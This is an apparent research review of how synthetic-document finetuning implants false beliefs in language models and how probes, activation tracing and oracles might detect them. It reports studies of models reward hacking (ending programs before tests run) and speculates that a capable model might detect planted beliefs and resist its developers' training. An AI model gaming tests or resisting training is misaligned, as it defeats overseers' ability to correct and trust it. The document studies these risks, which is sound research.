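Falsehoods should also come from both phases. Pretraining data already contains widespread ones, such as popular misconceptions. A probe for source should classify a misconception from pretraining as early and an implanted truth as late, while a probe for truth would give them the opposite labels.

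*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an older study, did label facts by their source, but it examined knowledge editing, in which an algorithm directly calculates a change to the weights that makes the model give a new answer. The researchers edited 1,000 facts with each of four methods in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and kept those for which the model also gave the new answer to a rephrased prompt. They then trained a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. Its input was the activations at the last token of the prompt, the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens, or both.

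They report F1 scores, which combine the share of edits the classifier finds with the share of facts it flags as edited that really were. Guessing would give about 50%. The results for GPT-J on one set of facts show how much the score depends on the editing method.

| Editing method | Activations only | Output probabilities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.8% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| MEMIT | 80.2% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
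| MEND | 60.4% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| MALMEN | 49.7% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| No edits | 48.0% | 46.3% | 48.0% |

As a check, shown in the last row, the researchers trained the classifier on the same facts in the unedited model. It failed, which shows that the two groups of facts did not differ before editing. ROME and MEMIT locate where a fact is stored and change the weights there, while MEND and MALMEN use a second network to predict the required change. ROME and MEMIT edits were easier to detect, probably because they made the model unusually confident in the new answer. For MALMEN, the activations gave no detectable signal, and the classifier worked only from the output probabilities.

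A classifier for source can therefore succeed by measuring confidence, a problem that also affects the training-order signal. In one of the study's two datasets, all the edits were also false, so truth could have helped the classifier there. The researchers left facts learned through fine-tuning to future work. SDF could well be harder to detect than ROME, because it spreads a claim over thousands of varied documents and many small weight updates instead of forcing one answer at one place. But no result for an editing method can settle this, because the four methods in the table differ so widely.

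### Looking for "false" in the middle layers

Probes need labelled examples, and any quirk those examples share can mislead the probes. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a method that needs no examples of implanted claims. They checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the middle of the network when the model processes a claim, even if the model never writes them.

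Their instrument is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes. A model chooses its next word by multiplying the activation vector of its last layer by a large matrix U, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Vectors from earlier layers are not yet in the right form for U. The lens therefore translates them with another matrix, J, which approximates how a change in the vector h of a given layer would change the vector of the last layer:

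token scores = U · normalize(J h)

The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the activations at that layer would lead the model to output. The researchers used 24 short general texts to calculate J for layers 8 to 32 of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer Alibaba model.

They then listed 15 English words for falsehood, error and confusion, such as "wrong" and "incorrect". They added 35 Chinese words for the same ideas because this model's middle layers often produce Chinese words. At each position in the text and each layer, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were on the list. The final score is the average count for layers 16 to 28.

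The paper is mainly about a different way of implanting claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt that states the fact. They wanted the model to learn to accept any claim in this part of the prompt, so that researchers wouldn't need to train a new model for each claim. For comparison, they also trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The table gives the scores just after a model has processed a claim in its prompt.

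| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| SDF model | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model | A false claim from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Model trained to accept claims in the prompt | True | 0.010 |
| Model trained to accept claims in the prompt | False | 0.013 |

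The original model produces about one falsity word for every two readings of a false claim, and almost none for true ones. After SDF, the score for the implanted claim is as low as for a true fact. The same models still produce falsity words for other false claims, so SDF did not simply remove their ability to detect falsehoods. Averaging over the tokens of an answer gave a similar pattern, but the reading at the end of the claim is a cleaner comparison because the researchers sometimes had to use answers written by another model.

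The score for other false claims did fall from 0.534 to 0.324, possibly because SDF makes a model more willing to accept false things in general. When Sutradhar and Roger asked whether invented minerals, rivers and companies were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. The SDF models gave it 34% and were no less confident about things that do exist. The lens might also have been less accurate on the fine-tuned models, since the researchers had fitted it to the original model, but fitting a new lens to each fine-tuned model did not change the results.

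Whether the score measures belief is less certain. The researchers challenged two models twice about each claim and compared how often each model kept its position with its falsity score for that claim. One model had been trained to accept claims in the prompt, and the other was a version of it trained further not to mention the prompt as its source. The further-trained version kept its position less often on claims with higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.37. For the other model, the correlation was 0.03. The score can separate a model that rejects a claim from one that accepts it, but it doesn't reliably show how firmly a model holds a particular claim.

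The lens results seem to conflict with those of the adversarial probes, which detected most implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B, but the findings are compatible. The lens registers only signs of falsehood that would make the model more likely to output a word on the list. A probe can use any consistent difference, such as an association with surprise or hypothetical scenarios, even one that never makes the model more likely to output "wrong". The two studies also used different models, claims and documents, and the 40 facts implanted together in one Llama model may have been weaker implants than facts implanted singly.

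The lens scores also contain almost no information about where a claim came from, since they were near zero for facts from pretraining, claims implanted through SDF, and claims that appeared only in the specially trained model's prompt. A model that had lost every sign that 450°F is false might still represent it as recently learned. Researchers could test for this by using the same lens with a different list of words, such as "recent", "new" and "updated". Including true implanted facts would help them check that the scores for these words don't just reflect falsehood.

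## What else does fine-tuning on planted documents change inside the model?

After SDF on the cake claim, a model can represent 450°F much like a true fact and still process unrelated text differently than it did before fine-tuning. Without seeing the training data, Minder, Dumas and colleagues used such changes to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

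### Subtracting one model from the other

The method needs the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it. The researchers gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens j, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the results:

δ(j) = average of [h fine-tuned(j) − h original(j)]

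Averaging mostly cancels out the differences that depend on the particular text, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model adds to its activations on any text.

The researchers read the shift by inserting it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a token, then recording which tokens the model favoured. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. For a small Gemma model trained on false claims about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art".

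The researchers also multiplied the shift by the largest factor that still gave coherent text and added it to the activations while the model wrote. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response began with a title about a cake-baking method.

The 33 fine-tuned models came from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact through SDF. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six on a game in which they hide a secret word, and one on number sequences that made it prefer cats. For each model, a GPT-5 agent received the tokens and the amplified texts and could send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its original. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the two models did so for 39%, even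 with 50 prompts.

Details were harder to recover. The first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent on 1%. For an SDF model, recognizing that the documents were about baking earned a 2, and a higher score required naming specific claims, such as the 450°F temperature.

### Is the shift a sign of late training?

In another comparison, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the pretrained model, so the difference reflected both the long chat training and the brief training on planted documents that followed it. The agent identified the five false facts tested about as well as before, so the planted documents dominated the difference despite being a much smaller dataset.

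The shift could be an effect of recency, or it could arise because the planted documents were much narrower than the chat data. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace when the researchers examined it separately, and training on a broad specialist field left a weaker trace than training on the planted documents. Late training alone is therefore not enough to produce a strong shift. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on the planted documents before the chat data and checking how much of the shift remains.

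The researchers also tested whether the shift affects the model's predictions. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's value for the same text. The loss on the planted documents rose, which means the shift had helped the model predict them. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model. The researchers interpret the shift as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always expecting text about baking, but it then expects baking in other texts too. In a Gemma model, the loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

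The model therefore uses this trace in its computation. But the experiment shows only that the trace makes the model assign more probability to a certain topic, not that any later layer uses it as evidence of recent training.

It also doesn't show that the model can detect the change. An observer can compare the models from before and after fine-tuning, but the shift is present on every text, so the fine-tuned model has no unshifted activations of its own to compare against. The training-order probes of Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead compare early and late names within a single finished model, which a model could in principle do itself.

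### How readily a planted fact comes up

The trace depends heavily on what else is in the training data. Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents at 40,000 and added varying amounts of web text. Even one web text for every ten planted documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Dilution can also make a model learn the false facts less well. This happened in Llama 3.2 1B with even the smallest addition of web text, which removed the readable trace. The effect on learning was smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, though some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model at every ratio. Using fewer planted documents also weakened both the trace and the learning.

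Slocum and colleagues found a matching pattern in what models write. Their fine-tuned models sometimes brought up the planted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on documents claiming that the drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval mentioned Relyvrio in advice about careers in healthcare policy. The web text in the training data made this less common, and the tag in front of each planted document reduced it further.

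The tag works as a trigger. Training computes no loss on the tag itself, so the model learns to write about the claim after the tag but doesn't learn to write the tag. Ordinary conversations don't contain the tag, so the claim comes up less often. When the researchers used the tag without web text, the claim became more prominent again. When they included the tag in the loss, the model adopted the claim less fully on some tests. Even with web text and the tag excluded from the loss, models mentioned the planted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

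Prominence also affects how models answer questions about their own training. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Models trained without the tag or web text sometimes named the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when the question described the information as true. They seem to have given whichever answer was easiest to produce, with no sign that they recognized it as false. Using the tag and web text together almost eliminated these answers.

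Some researchers have the opposite problem. They implant a fact to see how the model acts on it in a safety evaluation, but the model recalls the fact only when asked directly. To make the fact more prominent, they have left out the tag and sometimes the web text as well. Writing documents closer to the evaluation can also help. If the test involves editing TypeScript code, for instance, a document about European rules for TypeScript services may work better than one about European attitudes to programming. Putting the evaluation's own prompts in front of the documents had the strongest effect, but it made some models produce text like a web page's instead of an assistant's.

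This complicates any test of whether models discount what they learned late. If a model doesn't use a planted fact during a task, it may be discounting the fact or may have failed to recall it. Asking about the fact directly in a separate conversation can't distinguish these cases, because a model can give the planted answer there and still fail to recall it during the task.

### Invented things begin to seem real

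Planted documents can also change how a model treats names that never appear in them. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one such change reality drift. They ask the model whether something is real or fictional, start the answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

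The separation is the average p for real things minus the average p for invented ones. It is 1 if the model distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if it doesn't distinguish them at all.

Sutradhar and Roger applied this test to their 25 single-fact SDF models, all versions of Qwen3-8B. They matched 24 invented names with real ones of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. Separation fell from 0.938 in the original model to an average of 0.620 after SDF. The whole drop came from the models accepting invented names, because the average p for the real names rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963. For famous fiction such as Hogwarts, separation fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.925.

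Nutter and colleagues found larger changes in models trained on documents about a behavioural quirk, such as self-promotion. The documents are news articles, evaluation reports and company messages that describe an AI model with the quirk. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave an average probability of 55% that Harry Potter is real, up from 1%.

The researchers suspected that the damage came from running SDF on a model that had already become a chat assistant. They therefore trained the LoRA add-on on the pretrained model and attached it to the finished assistant, a procedure they call grafting:

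grafted weights = assistant weights + change learned on the pretrained model

The table gives the separation between real and invented names. The two research groups used different name lists and documents, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Model and planted material | Original | SDF on the assistant | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one false fact | 0.94 | 0.62 | not tested |
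| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B, quirks | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, quirks | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

Grafting avoided most of the damage in all three cases, possibly because the grafted models had learned the planted material less thoroughly. The grafted Llama models, for example, displayed the quirks much less. But for the false facts, Nutter and colleagues also compared the grafted models with earlier versions of the ordinary SDF models that believed the claims about as strongly. The separation was 0.81 in the grafted models and 0.60 in the ordinary ones.

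The developers of OLMo-3-32B have released versions from several points in its training. The researchers trained add-ons on different versions using the same documents, then attached each one to the final assistant, which had a separation of 0.72 without any add-on. The add-on from before chat training left the separation at 0.70, while those from later versions reduced it to between 0.42 and 0.49. Training on the same documents can therefore reduce the separation much more after chat training than before it.

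In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on the planted documents first and then ran a small chat training of their own. The model accepted the made-up things in the documents, but its belief in other made-up names was only 5 points higher than in a control model. So training a model on planted documents doesn't have to make it accept other invented names. Grafting was less successful here and avoided only about a third of the drift.

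The masked tag also reduced Qwen3-14B's average belief in made-up things, from 59% after ordinary SDF to 28%, though the model then showed the planted quirks less. Sutradhar and Roger found something similar with their model that accepts claims from its prompt. It had trained on far more false facts than the single-fact models but kept a separation of 0.842. The prompt in front of each of its documents may have limited the effect in ordinary use, but its training data also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers, which may have contributed.

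An outside tester can notice reality drift without the original model, because the tester knows that orrenite doesn't exist. The fine-tuned model can't use this check, because its own judgement of what exists has changed. A model might otherwise suspect a planted claim because it mentions unfamiliar people or companies, but reality drift may make the model accept unfamiliar names more readily after SDF.

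### True and false statements move closer together

A small experiment posted on a forum in 2025 looked for a similar effect on statements. Its author fine-tuned Llama-3 models with three and eight billion weights, each on one of three blatant falsehoods, using 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents per falsehood. A truth probe then estimated the probability that each of 40 simple statements was true, including one that placed the Great Wall in China. The table shows the larger model's average probability for the true statements minus its average for the false ones.

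| Fine-tuning data | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic that depends on location | 0.67 |
| Airline conversations | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.75 |

Training on each of the three false datasets narrowed the gap, including in the smaller model. The gap remained narrower when the author fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model, so a change in the direction for truth doesn't fully explain the result. The author concludes that training on false facts makes truth less linearly separable.

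Training on the mathematics problems weakens that conclusion, because it narrowed the gap more than training on the baking documents did, even though the problems contain no planted falsehood. Training on an unusual kind of text could therefore be the cause. A better control would be SDF documents about true facts, with the same style and length as the false ones.

A probe can also stay accurate when the gap narrows. If it gives every true statement 0.7 and every false one 0.3, the gap is only 0.4 but the probe still separates them perfectly. In Nutter and colleagues' probes of Llama-3.3-70B, the average gap between real and made-up things fell from 29 to 11 percentage points after quirk training. But the chance that the probe would score a statement about something real above one about something made-up barely changed, from 84 to 82%. In the smaller Qwen3-14B, that chance fell from 84 to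 65%, so the probe did become less accurate.

The Qwen probes and the model's answers also show different changes. In its answers, the model mainly became more likely to call made-up things real. The probe readings changed more for real things, falling from 76 to 60%, than for made-up things, where they rose from 45 to 50%. Sutradhar and Roger's finding that confidence in real things held steady therefore applies to answers, and the activations may have changed differently.

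### Tools that put activations into words

Newer tools try to describe activations in ordinary language, which might reveal planted material without any subtraction. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activation vectors. The user writes a question with placeholder tokens in front of it, and the researchers' code adds a vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder:

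h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activations already there. The oracle learns from about a million examples, which include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the one that produced the vector.

To test whether oracles can recover fine-tuned facts, the researchers invented 100 people and trained models on 500 short biographies and interviews about each. They gave the fine-tuned model only the words "My name is" and a name, then asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The prompt didn't contain the answers, so the oracle couldn't get them by reconstructing the text. In the open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The fine-tuned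 open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of the facts they had learned.

Running this test requires activations only from the fine-tuned model. But the oracle began as a copy of the original model and was trained only on that model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues also used oracles to identify harmful fine-tuning, and in that case they gave the oracles the difference between the two models' activations.

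*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a related tool, which learns to describe activations well enough that they can be reconstructed from the description. The researchers built the tool for four original models and applied it unchanged to 12 fine-tuned copies, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of text positions.

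These tools also make things up. *Activation Oracles* notes that the oracles often answer even when they have little information, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes answers that are too vague to check, and details that the oracles confidently invent when users ask for specifics. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised an oracle's score on their own set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but it still hallucinated frequently. Asking the same question repeatedly can improve accuracy. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 47% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers that came up in at least eight of ten attempts, 94% were right, but they had to discard about four-fifths of the cases.

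Researchers have also built oracles from models that already had the quirk or secret word the oracles were meant to find. These oracles rarely found it, possibly because the planted trait was present in all the activations they trained on, so they learned to treat it as normal. A fine-tuned model inspecting its own activations could have the same difficulty.

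## Do models treat a fact differently because of how or when they learned it?

A model might learn less from a text that looks unreliable during training. It might also give less weight, when recalling a fact, to something it learned late or from synthetic documents. A trace of how recently the model learned a fact would matter mainly at recall, because every fact is equally new when the model trains on it. Researchers have tested the effect of a source on learning much more directly than any effect at recall.

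### Learning which source to rely on

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with an alias as in the later work on training order. The training data also contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the definition's source and the rest links the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra. The tags were random strings, so they didn't indicate in themselves which source was more reliable.

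| Stage | Tag | Example of a definition | Questions and answers about the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Never fit Socrates |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None in training |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None in training |

When the researchers asked about the new aliases after the second stage, the model's answers matched an alias's definition more often if that definition had carried the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions and so did not reward this difference, which must have come from the first stage. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on one dataset changed how much the model learned from the next.

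The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with new aliases and tags. The model predicted the definitions themselves equally well with either tag, so it had learned both the reliable and the unreliable ones, but it used the reliable ones more in its answers.

The tag could even matter more than whether a definition was correct. In one variation, definitions with the reliable tag were correct 95% of the time, and those with the unreliable tag were wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag.

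One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. The researchers gave some second-stage definitions a tag the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they trained the model on both stages' data at once.

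### An effect of source without a readable label

The tag might influence how each update changes the model. Suppose that the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition. The loss on a related question then changes by about

change in question loss ≈ −η × (g definition · g question)

where each g is the gradient of the loss on one of the two texts. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. The researchers measured this alignment after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. It was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. This supports the explanation, but they don't know what causes the alignment.

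Alternatively, the model might store the tag and use it when it answers. The researchers tested this with linear probes on the activations for questions about an alias. The probes couldn't detect which tag the alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions, but the difference in behaviour appeared with both word orders.

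The source of a fact can affect what a model learns even when a linear probe can't detect that source in the model's activations. An auditor who examined only the activations could therefore miss the effect.

The experiment didn't test whether it matters when a fact was learned, because definitions with both tags appeared in the same training stage. It does suggest a way for models to resist planted documents. If machine-written text did little to help predict other text during pretraining, a model might learn to absorb less from documents that look machine-written.

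### Warnings on false documents

In 2026, researchers found that models often learn a claim from documents that explicitly label it false, even though a plain warning should be easier to use than a random tag. They call this effect negation neglect. They wrote synthetic documents about six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. At the start and end of each document, they added several sentences stating that the story was fabricated. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions.

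| What the model read | Answers in line with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

The last row shows that the model could understand the warnings, but training on the same text still made it adopt the claim. Extra warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Other labels, including ones that called the claims fictional, also failed to prevent this. With these labels, a smaller Qwen model's belief in the claims rose from 12% to above 97%.

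Belief in the claims fell to about 40% when the documents named the real winner of the race and gave similar corrections for the other claims. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced belief to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. The 7% was for the claim that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but sometimes filled in "dentist" when asked to complete a sentence about him. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the training loss, the figure fell to 1.6%.

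The training loss may partly explain why the position of the denial matters. A document with a warning at the top still contains the words "Ed Sheeran won", and each update on that document makes them more probable. A denial within the sentence changes the words the model learns to predict.

Still, a model can learn to predict such documents without adopting the claim. The researchers trained a smaller model on documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. This model predicted unseen documents as well as one trained without the questions, but it didn't adopt the claim. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. They conclude that models are biased toward representing the claims as true, but don't know where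 this bias comes from.

### Recognizing a document as fake and learning from it anyway

Slocum and colleagues had already found that warnings have little effect on belief in most implanted claims. They began each document with a sentence identifying it as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another version, they also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief only in the egregious claims, such as the 450°F oven temperature. In the later experiments, models strongly believed even blatant falsehoods, perhaps because the researchers had changed how they wrote the documents to implant claims more effectively.

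Subtler signs of reliability mattered even less. Slocum's team rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, and belief stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but the change also made the documents more generic.

When researchers asked, the original Llama model rated most sets of documents as highly synthetic, but it still learned the claims when trained on them. After SDF, models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did and, for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web text. Learning an implanted claim can therefore weaken a cue that the model could later use to recognize where the claim came from.

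One kind of instruction did prevent learning. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats with a system prompt that described a claim, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer held the claim. They suggest that the updates affected only the model's role-playing. But the prompt also supplied the claim, so the model could copy it instead of storing it in its weights. The negation neglect researchers ran a short test in which they described the claim in the user's message and left that description out of the loss. This alone kept the model from adopting the claim, which makes copying a plausible explanation.

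These findings limit how far the experiment with tags generalizes, but they don't contradict it. The first stage of that experiment contained thousands of questions that showed which tag to rely on, but pretraining may contain few cases where a warning surrounds a long false story and later text depends on heeding the warning. One of the negation neglect researchers proposes this explanation, though a small attempt to teach a model the pattern had mixed or negative results.

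A model may still reject an implanted claim because of its content. In an informal trial, the researchers trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on documents in which an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning but then treated it as fiction, such as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The researcher who reported this found no obvious mention of fiction in the documents and suspects that the learning rate was too low. The model seems to have inferred where the claim came from based on the kind of claim it was, as people do, and wrongly attributed it to fiction.

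### When a new answer contradicts an old one

A model that has learned two conflicting answers might prefer one because of when it learned it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied such conflicts using 150 invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a certain disease. They fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded sentences per fact, then changed the answer in every sentence and continued training.

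When the researchers asked an open question, such as what cures the disease, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when the researchers asked whether a particular answer was correct, the models accepted both the old answer and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

The two kinds of question place different demands on a model. In an open question, the answers compete, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

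P(old answer) + P(new answer) ≤ 1

If a model gives the new answer a probability of 0.95, it can give the old one at most 0.05. But when asked a separate yes-or-no question about each answer, it can give "yes" a probability of 0.9 both times, because those two probabilities don't have to sum to 1, and the training data contained nothing to indicate that the old answer had become wrong.

In open answers, models switch to the later fact, but they could do this without any information about which fact they learned later. The last updates made the new answer more probable, and training on the old one had stopped. In a separate experiment, training on unrelated facts alone made models much worse at producing facts they had learned, while their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly. The yes-or-no answers show no clear preference based on age. The experiment wasn't designed to isolate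 age, which would require training both answers equally and ensuring that recent updates favoured neither.

Davidson and colleagues also found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 confused old and new answers. They asked the models whether a song had held a given position on the Billboard chart in a given week. The models rejected songs that had held that position in the previous or following week less often than they rejected random songs from the top ten. This is confusion about when events happened, not about when the models learned the charts.

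SDF seems to displace the old answer more thoroughly, since a truth probe usually classified the old answer as false. Even when a model recalls both answers, it may keep the new one. Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in text before it answers. In one case, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. For six implanted claims, they also varied how much the model reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, and asked it to consider how reliable its knowledge was. More reasoning had almost no effect on its belief in the claims, and the model changed which answer it favored while reasoning at most about 10% of the time.

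When a model learns two conflicting claims at the same time, their prior plausibility can decide which one it adopts. In one negation neglect experiment, half the documents in a single training run supported a claim and half denied it within their sentences. One of the researchers recalls that belief in the more blatant falsehoods ended near zero. Age can't explain this result, because neither version was older.

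### An implanted belief that failed to guide later training

A model can also repeat an implanted belief without generalizing from it as researchers expect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn this sometimes become misaligned in other ways, such as deceiving users. A known remedy is to tell the model during this training that reward hacking is acceptable. They wanted to know whether a belief implanted before the training could have the same effect.

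Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, including when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and scored the resulting models on ten measures of misalignment, including willingness to frame a colleague.

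The documents increased misalignment. Average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs with the implanted belief, and from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs without it. When the instruction was in the prompt instead, reward hackers scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

A second experiment weighs against the explanation that the model discounted this belief because it came from late synthetic documents. The researchers used about 19,000 documents to associate reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. After the model learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Training on hacking without the documents had no such effect. If the model generally discounted late synthetic documents, this association should have been weakened too.

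Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can override one from pretraining, such as the link between hacking and misalignment. They also suspect that their documents strengthened that link. This would resemble negation neglect, because a document that argues against a connection still mentions both things together. The study didn't compare the same documents in early and late training, so it provides no direct evidence about the effects of source or recency. It shows that a model's answers about a belief don't always predict how that belief affects later learning.

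### Could a capable model resist planted beliefs?

In their paper on training order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a strategic model might use the signal to find implanted beliefs and decide when to act on them. During training, it might also use the signal to notice that the last few updates had made it favour a certain style of answer. It could then infer what its developers were trying to teach it and resist the change. They add that models might learn to use the signal without special training if this lowered their loss, but they have no evidence that models use it in ordinary operation.

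Developers have begun to add machine-written examples of well-behaved AI to training data. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that models could recognize these synthetic documents by their style and content, even without a signal of recency, because nothing else in the data refers to the people and events in them and language models are good at inferring who wrote a text. The post cites the experiment with tags by Krasheninnikov and colleagues as evidence that models can treat such documents differently. It suggests that a capable model could conclude that its creators had tried to give it a false picture of the world, and come to distrust them. The author calls the argument speculative.

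One reply cites Slocum's finding that how credible documents seem hardly affects what models learn. It recommends telling models that the documents are synthetic, and says this probably wouldn't make the training less effective. The experiments with warnings support that prediction, at least for factual claims. The post's author responds that models in Slocum's study did represent the most implausible claims differently from genuine knowledge, and that more capable models, with a more coherent picture of the world, might do the same with documents about AI behaviour. The author adds that the amounts of data are hardly comparable, because one project used 11 billion tokens of synthetic text and Slocum's team used about 20 million per claim.

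Another commenter questions when the model would make the inference. It would need to understand its situation while training on the documents, or remember them in detail later. By then it would have trained on synthetic text for many other purposes, so it would have little reason to single out these documents. The author replies that pretraining could leave the model with different representations of real and synthetic documents, which the assistant's personality could draw on when it emerges later.

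That reply assumes a trace that the model itself uses, which the probe experiments don't establish. Slocum's results also count against the simplest version of the worry. The researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a public article about SDF before implanting claims, and it adopted the claims as readily as without that training. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or grew with size. These models may not have connected what they knew about SDF with their own beliefs. A more capable model might, so the results don't rule out future resistance.

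### How much would a detector be worth to the model?

Even a model that could read the signal would need to determine whether a flagged fact was false. Suppose researchers planted 1 in every 1,000 facts a model learned, and the model has a detector that is right 90% of the time on both planted and ordinary facts. Out of 100,000 facts, the detector would correctly flag 90 of the 100 planted facts and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 99,900 ordinary ones.

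| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | 90 | 10 |
| Ordinary facts | 9,990 | 89,910 |

Of the 10,080 facts the detector flagged, 90 (0.9%) were planted. A model that rejected every flagged fact would reject 111 ordinary facts for every planted one.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of planted facts flagged / share of ordinary facts flagged)

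The prior odds here are 1 to 999, and a flag multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 9 to 999. A second suspicious feature in the claim, such as an odd style, might multiply the odds by 9 again. The probability would then reach 7.5%, provided the two signs are independent.

Most facts that developers teach a model late may be true, so lateness could be a poor sign that a fact was planted. If a tenth of late facts were planted, a detector that identified late facts perfectly and flagged them all as planted would be wrong about 90% of them.

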